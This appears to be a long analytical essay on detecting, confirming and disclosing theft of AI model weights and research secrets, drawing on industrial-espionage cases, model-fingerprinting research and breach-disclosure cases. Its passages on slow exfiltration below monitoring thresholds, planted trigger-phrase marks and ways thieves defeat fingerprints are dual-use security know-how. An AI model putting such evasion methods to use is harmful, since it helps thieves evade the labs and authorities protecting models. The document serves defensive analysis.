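Nortel may have had an earlier warning. A former head of the Asia-Pacific unit at Canada's intelligence service says that his agency noticed unusual traffic starting in the late 1990s and told Nortel's executives that hackers were taking their intellectual property. "They didn't do anything," he says in a Bloomberg article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Collapse of Nortel and the Rise of Huawei*. This is one man's recollection some two decades later, but if he is right, the failure at Nortel was less a lack of detection than managers not acting on the warning.

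Nortel took at least four years to discover the hackers in its network, and the public didn't learn of them for about eight more. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2009 and sold its businesses to other technology companies without telling potential buyers about the breach, according to CTV News' *Hackers had widespread access to Nortel's network*. Whether the theft contributed to the collapse is disputed. The hackers' identity is also disputed, because someone elsewhere could have routed the traffic through China.

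### American Superconductor

American Superconductor (AMSC) made control systems for wind turbines. Its largest customer, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, had more than $800 million of orders with it. Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who ran an engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. On 7 March 2011, he downloaded the control systems' source code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. The US Department of Justice describes the scheme in *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*.

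Later the same month, Sinovel began refusing AMSC's shipments. AMSC discovered the theft in June, according to EE Power's *China's Sinovel indicted in the United States for stealing AMSC trade secrets*. Its technicians were inspecting a malfunctioning Sinovel turbine in the Gobi Desert and could not find the fault, so they copied the control software and sent it to the research centre in Klagenfurt. Engineers there found that the turbine appeared to be running a stolen version of AMSC's own program, as Bloomberg's *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies* describes.

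AMSC made the matter public in September 2011, after Austrian police arrested the employee. Greentech Media's *American Superconductor files suit against China wind giant Sinovel* quotes AMSC's chief executive as saying the company had evidence that senior Sinovel staff paid the employee.

A lag of three months is short by the standards of espionage, but it did little to help AMSC. The company lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half of its workforce. According to the US Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, a court put AMSC's losses from the theft above $550 million and fined Sinovel the legal maximum of $1.5 million in 2018, and Sinovel settled with AMSC for $57.5 million. Sinovel could use the code as soon as it arrived, so most of the commercial damage was probably unavoidable once the code was copied.

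### CuckooBees and the chip industry

In May 2022 the security firm Cybereason described a hacking campaign, which it called Operation CuckooBees, against technology and manufacturing companies in North America, Europe and Asia. It blamed Winnti, a hacking group it linked to the Chinese state. The group had operated undetected since at least 2019, about two years or more before Cybereason began investigating in 2021. The hackers hid parts of their software inside a Windows logging system that security products rarely inspect.

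Cybereason estimated that the hackers took hundreds of gigabytes in total from several companies, which it did not name. Cybereason sells detection software, so it had a commercial interest in dramatic findings. Still, its estimate is within an order of magnitude of the size of a frontier model's weights, and the companies did not notice the data leaving.

Intruders were in the systems of the Dutch chipmaker NXP from late 2017 until early 2020, the newspaper NRC reported in November 2023. The intrusion was discovered after investigators looking into a break-in at the airline Transavia found connections to NXP's systems. NXP had mentioned a compromise in a little-noticed passage on cyber risks in its 2019 annual report, and it said the incident had done no material damage.

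ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, disclosed in February 2023 that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. It called the theft immaterial to its business and reported it to the authorities. It did not publish the dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long the theft went unnoticed or judge how good the company's monitoring was.

### What carries over to AI labs

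Ding and Karabasevic both had jobs that gave them access to what they stole, so much of what they did looked like ordinary work. The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's figures also gained access by being hired, and the median victim took 122 days to notice them. AI labs employ thousands of researchers and engineers, many of whom rivals would like to recruit, and there is no obvious reason to expect labs to discover insider theft faster.

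No automatic alarm exposed any of the main thefts whose discovery is public, though Google's monitoring did flag Ding's second, smaller batch. An employee noticed the theft at Nortel, AMSC found out when a turbine behaved abnormally, Google heard about a presentation, and the theft at NXP came to light through a hack of an airline. A lab could get lucky in the same ways, but some of them are less likely with model weights.

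AMSC could examine the stolen code because Sinovel put it into machines that AMSC's technicians could visit. A lab would have no such access to a stolen model that a government ran on its own computers for its own analysts. But a thief who needs investors or customers has to advertise, as Ding did when he claimed that he could build an AI supercomputer modelled on Google's.

Outside warnings may matter more for labs than for most companies. An intelligence agency watching a foreign hacking group might see a stolen model before the lab notices the theft. The warning then has to reach someone at the lab who can act on it. One former official says Canada's intelligence service noticed signs of theft at Nortel, but Nortel's managers ignored a warning. Google accepted a signed statement from a suspect. At both companies, a rule requiring a full search of the person's or account's past activity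 after any confirmed incident would have been more useful than better sensors.

### Why weights could be different

A lab's weights are easier to guard than Google's design documents were, because few people have a reason to copy them. If only 20 people can approve access to a file, its owner can investigate every unexpected copy, which is impossible when 160,000 people can open the file. The older victims also had nothing like the two-person approvals and bandwidth limits that Anthropic describes. Both differences are good reasons to expect that a lab would notice a theft of its weights sooner than the espionage cases suggest.

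The size of the weights protects them less against a patient intruder, however. An intruder who stays for 122 days can move 2 terabytes at an average of about 1.5 megabits per second. Over 393 days, less than half a megabit per second is enough. Brown and colleagues' assumptions imply nearly 3 megabits per second of ordinary text for a million customers. A slow theft could therefore use less bandwidth than the legitimate traffic around it, and a lab that only watches for sudden bursts would miss it. To catch the theft, the lab would have to notice that data was going somewhere new, or detect the intruder reading the weights.

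How quickly a lab discovered a theft would also depend on where the copying took place. Dwell-time statistics cover whole corporate networks, including appliances that nobody monitors. The servers that hold weights should be monitored much more closely. But an intruder can spend months in less protected parts of the network, collecting passwords, and enter the weight servers only on the day of the theft. The lab might then detect the copying within minutes and learn only afterwards that the intruder had been in its network for a year.

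Algorithmic secrets have none of these protections, and a researcher at an AI lab could copy a training method through a notes application as Ding did. Ding's 587 days is a realistic example of how long such a theft could go unnoticed at a rich company with extensive monitoring. Other thefts may take even longer to notice, since Ding left copies in a Google account where investigators could find them.

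### How long a stolen model stays valuable

Whether a lag of two weeks or four months matters depends on how quickly the stolen model goes out of date. One measure is how long it takes for an equally good model to become available for free. Banerjee suggests that open-weight models may trail the frontier by only a couple of months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average gap was about three months. If the gap is 90 days, a lab that discovers the theft after the median 14 days does so while the thief still has 76 days of advantage. A lab that takes the espionage median of 122 days would find out about a month after the advantage had ended, and one that takes 393 days would find out about ten months after.

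The comparison is rough, because dwell time starts with the break-in and the model's useful life starts with the copying. If an intruder needed 100 days to reach the weights and the lab found out on day 122, most of the model's useful life would still remain. The 90 days is also too short for a model that the lab has not released. If the lab keeps a model for internal use for six months and open models match it three months after its release, a thief who copies it at the start has about nine months before open models catch up, which is long enough for a typical espionage case to be discovered.

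Some buyers would want a stolen model even if it were no longer ahead of free ones. A model that can help someone find weaknesses in banking software can still do so after better models appear, and a thief who has removed its safeguards can keep using it without them. The theft adds less danger once an open model can do the same things equally well, but that might take much longer for dangerous abilities than for general ones if the makers of open models deliberately withhold them.

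Research secrets and hardware designs can stay valuable even longer. The files that prosecutors listed in the Ding case included specifications for the sixth version of Google's AI chip, which Ding had taken by April 2023. Google did not announce its sixth-generation chip until May 2024. Google took 587 days to find the theft, and the design had still not reached the market. A training method can also keep its value until other labs work it out.

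Late discovery does the most harm when the intruder still has access. A lab that finishes a major model every three months would produce about four in 393 days, and an intruder with access throughout could copy each one as it appeared, so the thief would never have an outdated model for long. If the lab found the intruder on day 393, it would be too late to protect those four models, but the lab could still protect later ones.

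## Confirming what was taken

A lab that finds an intruder on day 393 still has to work out what the intruder copied. Its investigators usually start from one oddity, such as a login from an unfamiliar machine, and must reconstruct months of activity from whatever records survive.

### From a suspicion to a finding

The lab needs to save those records quickly because companies set their logs to delete automatically after a fixed period. Someone has to turn off the deletion on the first day, before anyone knows whether the incident is serious. NHIMG, a publisher on the security of software accounts, advises companies to save enough evidence to explain what happened before revoking a suspect account's access. A lab that thinks its weights are being stolen at that moment should instead cut the connection immediately, even if this leaves a gap in the evidence.

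Staff can also destroy evidence by accident. According to IBM's *identifying exfiltrated data part 1*, traces of copied files can survive in a computer's memory and in temporary files on its disk, but a restart or a week's delay may erase them. Firewalls and remote-access devices keep traffic records that could reveal a bulk transfer, but the consultancy Sikich warns that these devices often have little storage and may lose their logs when they restart.

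Investigators then list the accounts the intruder controlled and search for every file those accounts opened. The list of accounts tends to grow, because one of the files may contain a password to another account. The rightful user may have used the same account on the same days, so investigators need to know which machine and session each action came from.

Working out what left the network is harder, because traffic records typically give the time, destination and size of a transfer but not its contents, which intruders encrypt. Investigators therefore reason from the size. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes, and complete records show that the affected machines sent 5 gigabytes to unknown addresses. Even a thief who compressed the weights fiftyfold would have had to send 40 gigabytes, so the whole model cannot have left by that route. If the machines sent 300 gigabytes, the transfer might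 have been compressed weights, training data or backups.

The same reasoning is no help with algorithmic secrets, because thousands of research documents would fit in those 5 gigabytes.

### "Access confirmed, copying not ruled out"

Many investigations end with proof that an intruder could open the files but no proof of whether the intruder copied them. One good record can show that copying took place, but investigators can rule it out only with complete records of every route out of the network for the whole intrusion. Logs that go back only 90 days miss the first month of a typical espionage case, and a month is long enough to send out a whole model.

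Forensic investigators told NetDiligence (2016), a cyber-risk company, that they could rule out a breach in about half of their recent cases, up from about a third historically. The other cases presumably include both confirmed breaches and unresolved ones. The figures are a decade old and come from work on data privacy. A frontier lab also ought to keep better logs than the average client of a forensics firm. Still, the figures suggest that a company should not expect its investigators to be able to rule out a breach.

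Companies in this position often announce that they found "no evidence" of theft. The security firm Rapid7 (2015) pointed out that a company can say this whether it has searched plentiful records or keeps no useful ones. A better statement describes the evidence that nothing was taken. In SecurityWeek's *Sumo Logic Completes Investigation Into Recent Security Breach*, the software company Sumo Logic reported "no proof of customer data impact" and added that outside forensic experts had verified its findings. The outside check helps, though readers still can't tell how complete the logs were. Fireworks later corrected the assurance it gave its customers in October, but that assurance may well have accurately described what it had detected at the time.

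### When a suspicion becomes a discovery

This uncertainty affects disclosure because legal deadlines run from "discovery", "awareness" or "determination", depending on the law. Suppose a lab notices an odd login on 1 March, confirms on 10 March that the intruder opened the folder containing the weights, and concludes on 20 April that the weights probably left the network. A regulator might say the lab was aware of an incident on 1 March or 10 March. The lab could argue that it determined there had been a theft only on 20 April. If the lab had closed the investigation on 11 March, it might never have made that determination.

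The lab decides how thoroughly to investigate, including how long to keep logs, whether to hire outside investigators and when to stop paying them. A lab acting in good faith may still end the search early because the work is expensive and tedious and its security team has other alarms to deal with. A lab can also end the search early to avoid learning what was taken, and an outsider would struggle to tell which had happened.

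Troutman Pepper (2022), a law firm, writes that a business that can't establish the scope of a personal data breach can either assume the worst and notify everyone or assume that nothing was taken and notify no one, and that both options carry legal risks. IBM notes that a company with missing file logs may have to make the costly assumption that the intruder took everything within reach. Acting on this assumption should be cheaper for weights, since a lab could make one confidential report to a government agency instead of writing to millions of customers.

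### A planted response to a secret phrase

A lab that can't confirm from its own records what was taken might still recognise a copy of its model that someone else has. To do so, it needs a model fingerprint, a feature of the model's behaviour or weights that identifies a copy.

Banerjee suggests training the model to give a particular response to a secret passphrase. The owner can then enter the phrase into a suspect service, using only an ordinary customer's access, and check the response. An accidental match is very unlikely if the response is long enough. *iSeal* (2025) describes an encrypted version of this technique, in which the chance that another owner picks the same key of *k* hexadecimal digits is 1 in 16^*k*, or about 1 in 4.3 billion for eight digits.

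A more serious problem is that the mark may not last. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, planted five older kinds of mark in a model with 3 billion weights and then trained it further on each of four public datasets. One kind survived all four, three survived between one and three, and one survived none. Thieves can also interfere with the mark deliberately. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that a malicious host could defeat ten published fingerprinting schemes, nine of them almost always. So although a match is strong evidence of copying, failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model wasn't copied.

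The owner also has to add the mark before the theft. A lab that adds it in the last stage of training will not find it in a copy stolen halfway through.

Sun and colleagues tried to make a sturdier mark by spreading it across a whole subject. They trained models to end their answers to maths problems with sentences that follow a private set of grammatical patterns but can use any words. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new maths problems and declares a match if more than 22 answers fit a pattern. They chose that threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it at most once in a thousand tests, assuming that no more than 2.95% of its answers fit a pattern by chance.

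The mark survived all 57 tests on three marked models with 3 to 7 billion weights, including tests that compressed the models or reworded their answers. It also survived the further training on all four datasets. The researchers found no false positives, but they checked only three unmarked models. A test that wrongly flags a third of unmarked models would still flag none of three about 30% of the time, so the evidence for a low error rate comes mostly from the calculation.

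### Comparing answers

Some models have unintended traits that can identify their derivatives. In 2024, Llama3-V turned out to be an uncredited derivative of the Chinese model MiniCPM. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) recounts that it was exposed by having the models convert images of rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, into modern characters. Llama3-V's developers withdrew it.

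If the model has no such quirk, its owner can compare ordinary answers statistically. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent random prompts to a suspect model and recorded the first token of each reply. They counted how often these tokens matched those from the supposed parent and from unrelated "control" models. If the suspect matched the parent significantly more often than it matched every control, they concluded that it was derived from the parent.

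Researchers tested a method for identifying derived models on more than 600 models. It found 80% to 90% of the derived ones, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct. The largest models had only 4 billion weights, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. They warn that heavy further training can hide a relationship between models and that similar training data can make unrelated models look related.

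Results on a harder set of models were much worse. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used LeafBench, a collection of 149 model versions descended from seven base models and modified in many ways. The paper's method swaps a few words in each prompt and measures how the answer changes. With 200 queries per model and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 36.6% of the true derivatives, the best result among the five answer-only methods compared.

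Those error rates would make mass screening unreliable. If a lab tested 1,000 suspect services and five were running copies of its model, it could expect to catch about two of the five and wrongly flag about ten others.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) presents a test whose false-positive risk can be calculated exactly. A language model remembers text from late in its training slightly better than earlier text. The owner knows the order of the training text and can check whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to the later passages. If the owner shuffled the text at random, an independently trained model could show this pattern only by chance, and the owner can calculate the probability of that happening.

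The test was run on more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion weights. For all but six, the probability of getting the result by luck was at most 1 in 100 million. In three of those six, the fine-tuning had badly damaged the model, so a thief who disguised a stolen model this way would be left with a much worse one. The test works best if the service provides the probabilities behind its answers, but it can also work from text alone. The effect is tiny, so the owner needs a lot of queries. Testing each model in one family took about 5 million tokens.

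### Comparing weights

An owner can confirm a theft much more easily with access to the suspect's weights, which is possible if the thief publishes the model or a court orders a company to let an expert examine its model.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether two models were trained independently. Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of small calculating units, and their order does not affect the output. Training starts from random weights, so the 500th unit in one lab's model has no reason to resemble the 500th in another's. In a fine-tuned copy, the units keep their original positions. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs are in matching positions.

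Researchers ran a test on all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its parent's original training. The test gives an exact false-positive probability if the owner trained the model in a standard way. A thief could defeat it by reordering the model's units, so the researchers designed a second test that first realigns them. It also identified the related models, but its false-positive rate is only an estimate from 141 unrelated pairs.

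Zhang and Goldstein's method, which also compares weights, found every derivative on LeafBench at a false-positive rate of 1%. Another weight test, from *SELF* (2025), found 97.9% of them and missed a model that contained only a small share of the original's weights. *SELF* lists 65 models in LeafBench, while Shao and colleagues list 149, so these scores are not strictly comparable with the 36.6% found from answers alone, but the gap is too large for the different model counts to explain much of it.

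A match between two models' weights shows that they share an origin, but not which was copied from the other or whether the copying was permitted. For instance, Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu, the model leaked from Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published.

A match between two models can also be disputed. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community, compared how widely the weights vary in each layer of different models. Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B had an average correlation of 0.927, whereas most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei's research division denied this within a day and said it had developed and trained the model independently (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab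 denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025).

Yoon and colleagues compared only twelve models, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, so their data cannot show how rarely a score of 0.927 arises by chance. But Zhang and Goldstein later ran the method on LeafBench, where it found 99.2% of derivatives at a 1% false-positive rate. That result makes the accusation harder to dismiss, but it is not enough to prove it against a named company.

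### Theft or distillation?

A competitor's model may give similar answers to a lab's own because the competitor stole the weights, distilled the lab's model, or independently trained a model that behaves similarly. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its true derivative.

Some research does not distinguish modified copies of a model from models distilled from it. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, treats both as "derived" from the original. That is reasonable for enforcing a licence, but a lab deciding whether to report a security breach needs to know which it has found. The tests differ in how well they can tell the two apart.

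| Test | If someone copied the weights | If someone distilled the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response to a secret phrase | Match, unless the thief has removed the mark | Probably no match |
| Sentence patterns across a subject | Match | Match, if the distiller asked about that subject |
| Similarity of ordinary answers | Often similar | Often similar |
| Memory of training order | Usually a match | Possibly a match |
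| Comparison of weights | Match | No match |

The entries on planted marks come from an experiment by Sun and colleagues, who distilled marked models using 1,000 answers. The sentence patterns passed to the new model, but none of the five older marks did. Even when only 50 of the answers were about maths, the new model used the patterns in 57 of 100 test answers, well above the threshold of 22. Because the patterns survive distillation, finding them in a model is weaker evidence that its weights were stolen than finding one of the older marks. The test of training order has a similar weakness in principle, because a distilled model also depends on the original's training.

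Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a distilled model as independent because it starts from its own random weights. Comparing weights is therefore the cleanest way to tell a distilled model from a stolen copy, but a competitor will not volunteer access to its weights. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a test for distillation itself, but that test also requires the suspect model's weights.

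A lab that can query a suspect model only as a customer could check it for two marks planted earlier in the lab's own model. One is a secret phrase that triggers a set response, and the other is a pattern in the model's answers designed to pass to any model trained on them, as in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026). A response to the phrase would point to theft. If the suspect model shows only the pattern, that would suggest distillation, or theft by someone who then removed the response to the phrase. The lab could search its own service records for signs of distillation, but these can be hard to spot, so finding none would not prove theft.

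### A model that nobody outside can test

All of these tests need the suspect model's answers or weights, and a state that uses a stolen model privately provides neither. Banerjee thinks an owner could easily identify a model that a state published or sold access to, but a state has diplomatic reasons to avoid both.

Text written by the model might still get out, for example as propaganda. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested whether an owner could recognise a model from text alone. In one version of the test, the owner repeats the last part of training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained versions. This can work with a few hundred tokens, about the length of a short news story, but repeating the last 1% of a $100 million training run costs roughly $1 million each time. In small-scale experiments,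 the test stopped working after the model was fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

Otherwise, the lab depends on an intelligence service or a defector. If a spy brought out a copy of the stolen file, the lab could probably confirm the theft by comparing the weights. A defector's story would give the lab nothing to test, and an agency might withhold it to protect its source. If a warning arrived, perhaps two years after the theft, the lab would have to check its own records of who had read the weights. A log of 10,000 reads a day, at 200 bytes each, takes up about 730 megabytes a year, so a lab has no good reason to delete it after 90 days.

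## Why a lab might stay silent, and why it might speak

In 2023, OpenAI's executives decided not to tell outsiders that a hacker had stolen research discussions from the company. The hacker took no weights, but this is still the closest known example of a leading lab discovering a weight theft and keeping it secret from outsiders.

The New York Times report that revealed the case, reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), relies on two anonymous sources. Early in 2023, the hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement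 agency.

The newspaper's sources gave two reasons. The hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. The executives also took the hacker for a private person who, as far as they knew, had no connection to another country's government, so they saw no threat to national security.

If applied as a general rule, the OpenAI executives' point about customers would also excuse silence about stolen weights, because a weights file is not a customer record. Their point about national security depended on who they believed the hacker was. They may have been right, but private hackers can sell what they take, and some work for governments. The executives had not confirmed their belief, yet they used it as a reason not to contact the FBI, which was best able to check it.

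Some employees worried that China could steal the company's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager working on the safety of future AI systems, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but that the real reason was political. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. In the remarks the newspaper quoted, neither the spokesperson nor OpenAI's head of security addressed the decision not to call the FBI.

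Aschenbrenner alluded to the breach on a podcast, and the newspaper published the details in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting.

Executives in 2023 had less reason to fear a theft than they would have now. As late as June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told The New York Times that the company's latest technology would "probably not" be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. Anthropic has since delayed training a model while it improved security for its weights. A lab that discovered a theft today would find it much harder to argue that the theft did not affect national security.

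### Reasons to keep quiet

The obvious reasons for a lab to stay silent are commercial. Some customers might leave if they learned of a theft, even if it exposed none of their data, because a company that failed to protect its most valuable file may also fail to protect their documents. That worry is sensible, so it is a poor justification for not telling them.

News of a theft could attract investors or put them off. After Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling its Claude models, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told Fortune (2026) that the episode might help Anthropic's planned offering by making the company look strategically important. It might also make investors doubt the company's future profits if competitors could copy its technology. Stolen weights would raise more doubt than distillation, because the thief would have the whole model.

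If the theft makes the company less valuable, staying silent passes the loss to whoever buys shares before the theft becomes public. Economists have tried to measure how much concealment is worth to a company by comparing share prices after disclosed and concealed attacks.

Lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because a public statement gives potential plaintiffs a date and an admission, and a mistaken statement gives them something else to sue over. Fireworks had to correct what it told customers in October 2026, which shows why a company might want to establish the facts first. This can justify waiting for days or perhaps weeks, but once investigators know that the weights were taken, further waiting mostly protects the company. The lab could also make a confidential report that marks which points are uncertain, although a court might later order it to hand the report over.

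Publicity can help the thief. If intruders are still in the network when the lab announces the theft, they may destroy evidence or steal more while they can, so the lab should remove them first. If the lab identified a stolen copy through a secret phrase planted in the model, it should not reveal the phrase while the copy might be in use, because the thief could train the model to stop responding to it. But it can announce the theft without revealing how it recognised the copy. A confidential report to the police carries little of this risk.

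Trade-secret law gives a lab little reason to stay silent, though executives may also worry about it. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has value because others don't know it. Announcing that somebody stole a file does not reveal the file's contents. Google went to the FBI about Linwei Ding, and his trade-secret convictions have so far survived. A detailed public account of poor security could help a defendant argue that the lab had not taken reasonable steps, so a lab has reason to leave out some details. The serious danger to secrecy is that the thief might publish the weights, which the lab's silence won't prevent.

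Government agencies sometimes have a good reason to ask for silence. The police may want to watch a suspect, and an intelligence service may want to protect a source inside a foreign government who revealed the theft. A lab should take such a request seriously, but the request can only justify silence towards the public, because the government already knows. The lab would also be wise to get the request in writing, with a date for review. Otherwise it could keep using the investigation as an excuse long after the investigation has ended.

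A confidential report would address most of these worries, but not the fear of tighter regulation, because the lab would be telling the government that might restrict it. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba's distillation. Two days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and other countries could deploy them, and Anthropic responded by disabling access to the models worldwide. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports both events and does not suggest that one caused the other, but the timing might still make an executive hesitate to report a theft.

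A lab might hide a theft because it fears regulation. That fear is understandable, but it doesn't justify silence. Officials deciding whether labs need stricter security rules should know whether labs have lost their weights, and a lab that hides a theft withholds important evidence from them.

### Reasons to speak

A group that breaks into one lab will probably try others. If the first victim shares the intruder's internet addresses, tools and method of entry, other labs can search their own records for them. Labs already share this kind of information about distillation attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company traced some campaigns with help from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It also says the company shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities.

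However, a lab that discloses a theft to warn others helps its competitors and embarrasses itself. It might still warn them if it expected them to return the favour, or if an intermediary could pass on the warning without naming the lab. Without such an arrangement, a lab that considers only its own interests will share less than would be best for the industry.

Unlike a lab, the police can search a home, seize a computer, compel an internet company to hand over records and stop a suspect from leaving the country. Google's report allowed the FBI to search Ding's home before he could leave for Beijing. This help is most useful against an insider or a criminal within reach of the police. If the thief is an intelligence officer in another country, an arrest is unlikely, but the lab's government may still be able to find out who has the weights and what they are doing with them.

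Employees also make silence risky. A lab needs its security staff, engineers, lawyers and executives to deal with a major theft, and any of them might talk. If each person who knows independently has a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, 50 people would keep the secret for a year about 60% of the time, and 500 people less than 1% of the time. OpenAI's secret lasted 15 months after a company-wide meeting, so either the chance per person is much lower than 1% or employees tend to keep quiet together. Whistleblower protection may make employees more willing to talk.

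This risk can lead executives who want to keep a theft secret to tell fewer people inside the company. The investigators may then lack the help they need, and the engineers who could fix the weakness may never hear about it. OpenAI at least avoided that mistake by telling all its staff.

### What concealment cost Yahoo

Regulators can also charge a company for concealing a theft. *Altaba, Formerly Known as Yahoo!, Charged* (2018), a press release from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, describes how Yahoo learned of a huge theft almost immediately but didn't disclose it for almost two years.

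Russian hackers broke into Yahoo in December 2014. Within days, Yahoo's security team knew the hackers had stolen what the team called the company's "crown jewels", the names, email addresses, encrypted passwords and other details of hundreds of millions of user accounts. The team reported the breach to senior managers and the legal department. According to the SEC, Yahoo then failed to investigate properly or to consider adequately whether it had to tell investors, and it did not consult its auditors or outside lawyers about disclosure. For two years, its reports to shareholders mentioned only the risk of data breaches. Yahoo finally disclosed the theft in 2016, while it was completing the sale of its main business to Verizon.

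In 2018 Altaba, the part of Yahoo that remained after the sale, paid a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Yahoo had also agreed to pay $80 million to shareholders who sued over the failure to disclose, according to the law firm Davis Polk's note on the case, *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure*. Users sued separately over the stolen information.

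Yahoo's penalty and shareholder settlement come to $115 million. If a lab worth $1 trillion expected news of a theft to lower its share price by 1%, its shareholders would stand to lose $10 billion, about 87 times as much. Executives who cared only about the share price would not be much deterred by a punishment like Yahoo's, particularly if they thought the theft might never come out.

The SEC also said that it does not "second-guess good faith exercises of judgment" about disclosure. This policy reasonably leaves room for honest mistakes, but a well-advised lab might respond by carefully documenting its reasons for silence. Yahoo would have been harder to punish if its lawyers had met about the breach and written down a plausible argument for not disclosing it.

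### What concealment cost Uber's security chief

Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, was himself convicted for concealing a data breach. *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the appeal court's opinion, sets out the facts.

In 2014 a hacker found a login key to Uber's cloud storage in code posted publicly online and used it to download sensitive data about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating Uber's security. Uber hired Sullivan in 2015, and he testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data.

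In October 2016 hackers broke into Uber by almost the same route. They entered its private code store, found more keys and downloaded the unencrypted names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. No one at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and a group of colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the break-in as research under Uber's "bug bounty" programme, which rewards outsiders who report security flaws.

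Sullivan told Uber's chief executive about the contract, but he did not tell its general counsel, and he approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The new chief executive found out the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and concealing it. The Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* describes the offence as an attempted cover-up. In May 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (Business Law Today, 2025).

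Sullivan appealed. He argued that the non-disclosure agreement had authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeal court rejected this because an agreement signed after a break-in cannot make the break-in lawful. He also argued that the jury might have convicted him merely for withholding information that he personally had no duty to give the FTC. The court did not decide whether that alone would be a crime. It upheld the conviction because the jury must also have found that he caused Uber to withhold the information, and Uber accepted that it had a duty to provide it. The court issued its decision in March 2025 and an amended version that November. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026) for 29 June.

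Sullivan's conviction is a strong warning to a lab's security chief against paying off a thief, passing the theft off as research or lying to an agency that is already investigating. It is a weaker warning against saying nothing, because Uber was already under investigation for a nearly identical failure when Sullivan took active steps to hide the second breach. US courts generally require an active step like this to convict someone of misprision. A lab that fixed the weakness, answered every official question truthfully and volunteered nothing would be in a much better legal position than Sullivan was, unless another law required it to report the theft.

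Sullivan's methods would also help a lab less than they helped Uber. Criminals who want money may delete a list of licence numbers once the victim pays, but a lab could never confirm that they had deleted every copy of a valuable model. If the thief were an intelligence service, it would not sign the agreement.

### The labs' record on distillation

The labs have disclosed a good deal in 2025 and 2026, especially about other companies' misconduct. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic published the much more detailed account mentioned above, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic described how it had traced each campaign, in some cases to specific researchers, and said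 it had caught MiniMax's before MiniMax released the model it was training.

The US government soon took up the subject. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House memo of 23 April accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models.

In a June letter to the senators, Anthropic described its largest case yet. According to Freifeld, the company accused people working for Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 fake accounts to hold over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic sent the letter five days after the campaign ended, and Reuters reported it two weeks later. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

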